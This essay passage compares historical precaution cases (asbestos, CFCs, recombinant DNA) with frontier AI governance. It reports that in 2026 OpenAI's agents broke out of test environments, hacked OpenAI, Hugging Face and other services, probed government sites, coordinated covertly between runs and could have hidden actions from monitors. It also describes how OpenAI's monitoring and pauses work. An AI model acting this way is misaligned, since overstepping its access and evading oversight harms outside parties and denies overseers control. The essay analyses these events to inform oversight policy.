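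Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes asbestos dust, so the point of no return for each worker came decades before the illness. The European Environment Agency (EEA) cites an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease and saved €19 billion. The EEA expected asbestos to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the 35 years after its report.

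| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Asbestos in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1974 | 1974 | 1898 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | None | 1985 for the ozone hole, about 1988 for its cause | 1930 for asbestosis, 1955 for lung cancer |
| First binding action | 1976, after 2 years | 1978 in the United States, after 4 years | 1931, after 33 years |
| Main binding action | The same | 1987, after 13 years | 1999, after 101 years |
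| Harm in between | None known | Ozone loss that will last most of this century | Tens of thousands of deaths, and more every year since |

### What made the fast cases fast

Better evidence doesn't explain why some warnings were acted on sooner than others. Biologists acted soonest, though they had no evidence of harm, and asbestos kept killing people for decades after the evidence against it was overwhelming.

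The number of people who had to agree helps explain why some warnings were acted on sooner than others. In 1974 only a small group of laboratories could make recombinant DNA, and one agency paid for much of the work in the United States. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. But thousands of firms used asbestos, which was in brake pads, ships, schools and power stations.

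People also had much less to lose by stopping in the fast cases. Biologists lost a few months of some experiments, and Genentech, the first company founded to sell the results, didn't exist until 1976. DuPont fought restrictions on CFCs for years but accepted the need for international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. To deal with rivals who might carry on, the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. Asbestos, by contrast, had become entrenched in Collingridge's sense before most of the evidence arrived.

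It also mattered who was in danger. The biologists who wrote to *Science* would, along with their colleagues, have been the first to catch an escaped bacterium, and they could stop the experiments themselves. The people who inhaled asbestos had little say over whether their employers used it.

Frontier AI resembles the fast cases in some ways. Few companies can build the most capable models, and some of the loudest warnings come from the people who run them. But stopping would be much more expensive than it was for biologists in 1974, because these companies have already invested enormous sums. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to computing contracts worth up to $517 billion in eleven months.

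Governments also have less time to act on warnings about AI. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after Farman's paper, which is very fast for a treaty. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it grows 128-fold in that time. A government that responded to AI as fast as the world responded to the ozone hole would then be regulating a very different technology from the one it had been warned about.

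### Warnings that people forget

These cases could mislead because people remember warnings that came true. The EEA picked its cases for *Late Lessons* knowing they had ended badly. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 10 are right, and governments act in time on 5 of those 10. A book about the resulting disasters will cover only the five cases in which governments failed to act in time, and will leave out the five successes and the 90 false alarms.

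The EEA tried to answer this criticism in a second volume in 2013, which examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and concluded that only four were. The rest were real risks, open questions, or cases in which nobody had regulated anything. This is a useful check on the critics, but it doesn't estimate how often warnings are false, because people write about alarms that lead to expensive policies and hardly anyone records the warnings that officials correctly ignored.

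One of the four was the American swine flu scare of 1976. After the virus killed a soldier, the government quickly vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The vaccination program did more harm than the virus.

Recombinant DNA might count as a false alarm too, since the feared infections never happened. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But nobody could have known in 1974 that the infections wouldn't happen, and the precaution required a pause of only seven months. The case supports short halts that are easy to lift, but it provides little evidence about how people would handle a long one.

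### OpenAI stops twice

In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its own work on two occasions after its agents acted outside their test environments.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the findings of the UN's scientific panel on AI, report that between May and July agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. By the measures used for the earlier technologies, the gap between the first sign and the accepted evidence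 was about two months, and the break-ins happened during that time.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet, and decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, of the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

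The company's second reason for caution was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help, although Astra had no part in the break-ins. The government didn't order the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of it (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

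OpenAI used the time to isolate its experiments better and expand its monitoring. Automated detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

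OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. OpenAI had to stop again 23 days later.

This time a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. It paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

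The second pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again in future.

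During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected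 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The pauses are evidence that one company can stop despite competition. OpenAI stopped alone, and says that the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down.

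But these halts were short, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into another company, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped before anything had gone wrong. The biologists also had an easier containment problem, because bacteria don't look for ways to escape. OpenAI's isolated environments correspond to the sealed cabinets of Asilomar, and training a model to respect restrictions corresponds roughly to using weakened bacteria. But when OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and restarted the tests, the agents built a new one within days.

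### The authority to refuse

*Who Can Say No?* is about the people who would have to act on a warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. Under this definition, the ability to warn, audit or publish doesn't count as control. A working off switch isn't enough unless somebody has the authority and the time to decide to use it.

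They name five institutional conditions. Somebody needs *information* about the problem, *authority* to intervene, *independence* from those who want to go ahead, and *accountability* for the choice. All four must be in place in *time*, because they are useless once nobody can change course.

To meet these conditions, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company record every consequential decision before acting on it, along with any objections and the name of the person who made it. They also want an independent supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, including starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside an isolated environment. Bank supervisors have comparable powers, which range from sending a warning letter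 to withdrawing a licence.

Their third proposal is to publish, for each new generation of models, how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had fixed beforehand. Suppose a company builds a model every two months, and each review takes three. After a year it has six models and four finished reviews. If automation cuts the building time to one month, it has twelve models and still four reviews. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished checking "review debt". They don't claim that building faster than one can check is always unsafe, so each company would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

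A good public answer to who can say no must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Without that last item, they say, the authority to stop is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI does fairly well by this standard, because it has given dates and numbers and has stopped twice. But its announcements name teams rather than an individual decision-maker, and they don't identify anyone outside the company who could have ordered a pause or prevented training from resuming.

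The proposals have weaknesses that Rosenbacke and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract that gave the supervisor its power, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think a law will eventually be necessary. A supervisor will also depend on the company for access and often for expertise. They support their gradual approach with a list of fifty older safeguards, from referees to quarantine, and say that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. The list has the same problem as a book of disasters, because it leaves out the single rules that were adopted and later forgotten. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the record they recommend.

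### Is monitoring empty without the power to halt?

Their definition of control supports a common objection to monitoring, that a monitor without the power to stop a disaster can only describe it better. Asbestos is a good example. British inspectors described the problem accurately in 1898, but Britain did not introduce its first asbestos rule until 33 years later.

The best reply is that information makes people willing and able to act. Farman and his colleagues had no power over any CFC factory, but their measurements helped produce a treaty that closed nearly all of them. At OpenAI, an audit of the agents' actions led managers to stop training they would otherwise have continued. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on this reply themselves. The only step they ask companies to take now is to publish who holds which powers and how long checking takes. Publication isn't control by their own definition,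 but they hope customers, investors and lawmakers will respond to it.

A regulator with the power to halt an activity may also fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years. It used many of those powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

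So the objection is too strong. A monitor's lack of powers lowers q, the chance that monitoring works in the earlier two-period example, but not to zero, because the monitor can still persuade people who have those powers. Its chance of persuading them depends heavily on how much time it has. Even for the ozone hole, persuasion took more than two years, although there were few producers, substitutes were on the way and there was a striking picture of the damage.

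AI companies have moved towards binding limits since the summer, though none is in force yet. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to a common limit on their models' capabilities until they can monitor them better. The proposal is in effect an if-then commitment for the whole industry.

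One measure Pachocki suggests is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. OpenAI reports that the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of its own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 (e^0.99) equally likely continuations, and GPT-4 among 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 2.0 continuations, but he doesn't know what they would be and isn't proposing that range as the limit. He wants to combine several measures because companies use different data and later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.

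Eight days later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei wants a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, while OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. The summer's incidents have persuaded several people who build AI, but not Trump, who had said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

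If a warning about AI leaves several years to respond, a monitor with no power to stop the work may be enough, because other people will have time to read its findings, debate them and pass a law. If it leaves only a few months, somebody must already have that power when the warning comes. OpenAI could pause within days in July because its managers needed nobody's permission. An outside monitor who had understood the traffic in May could only have asked OpenAI to pause.
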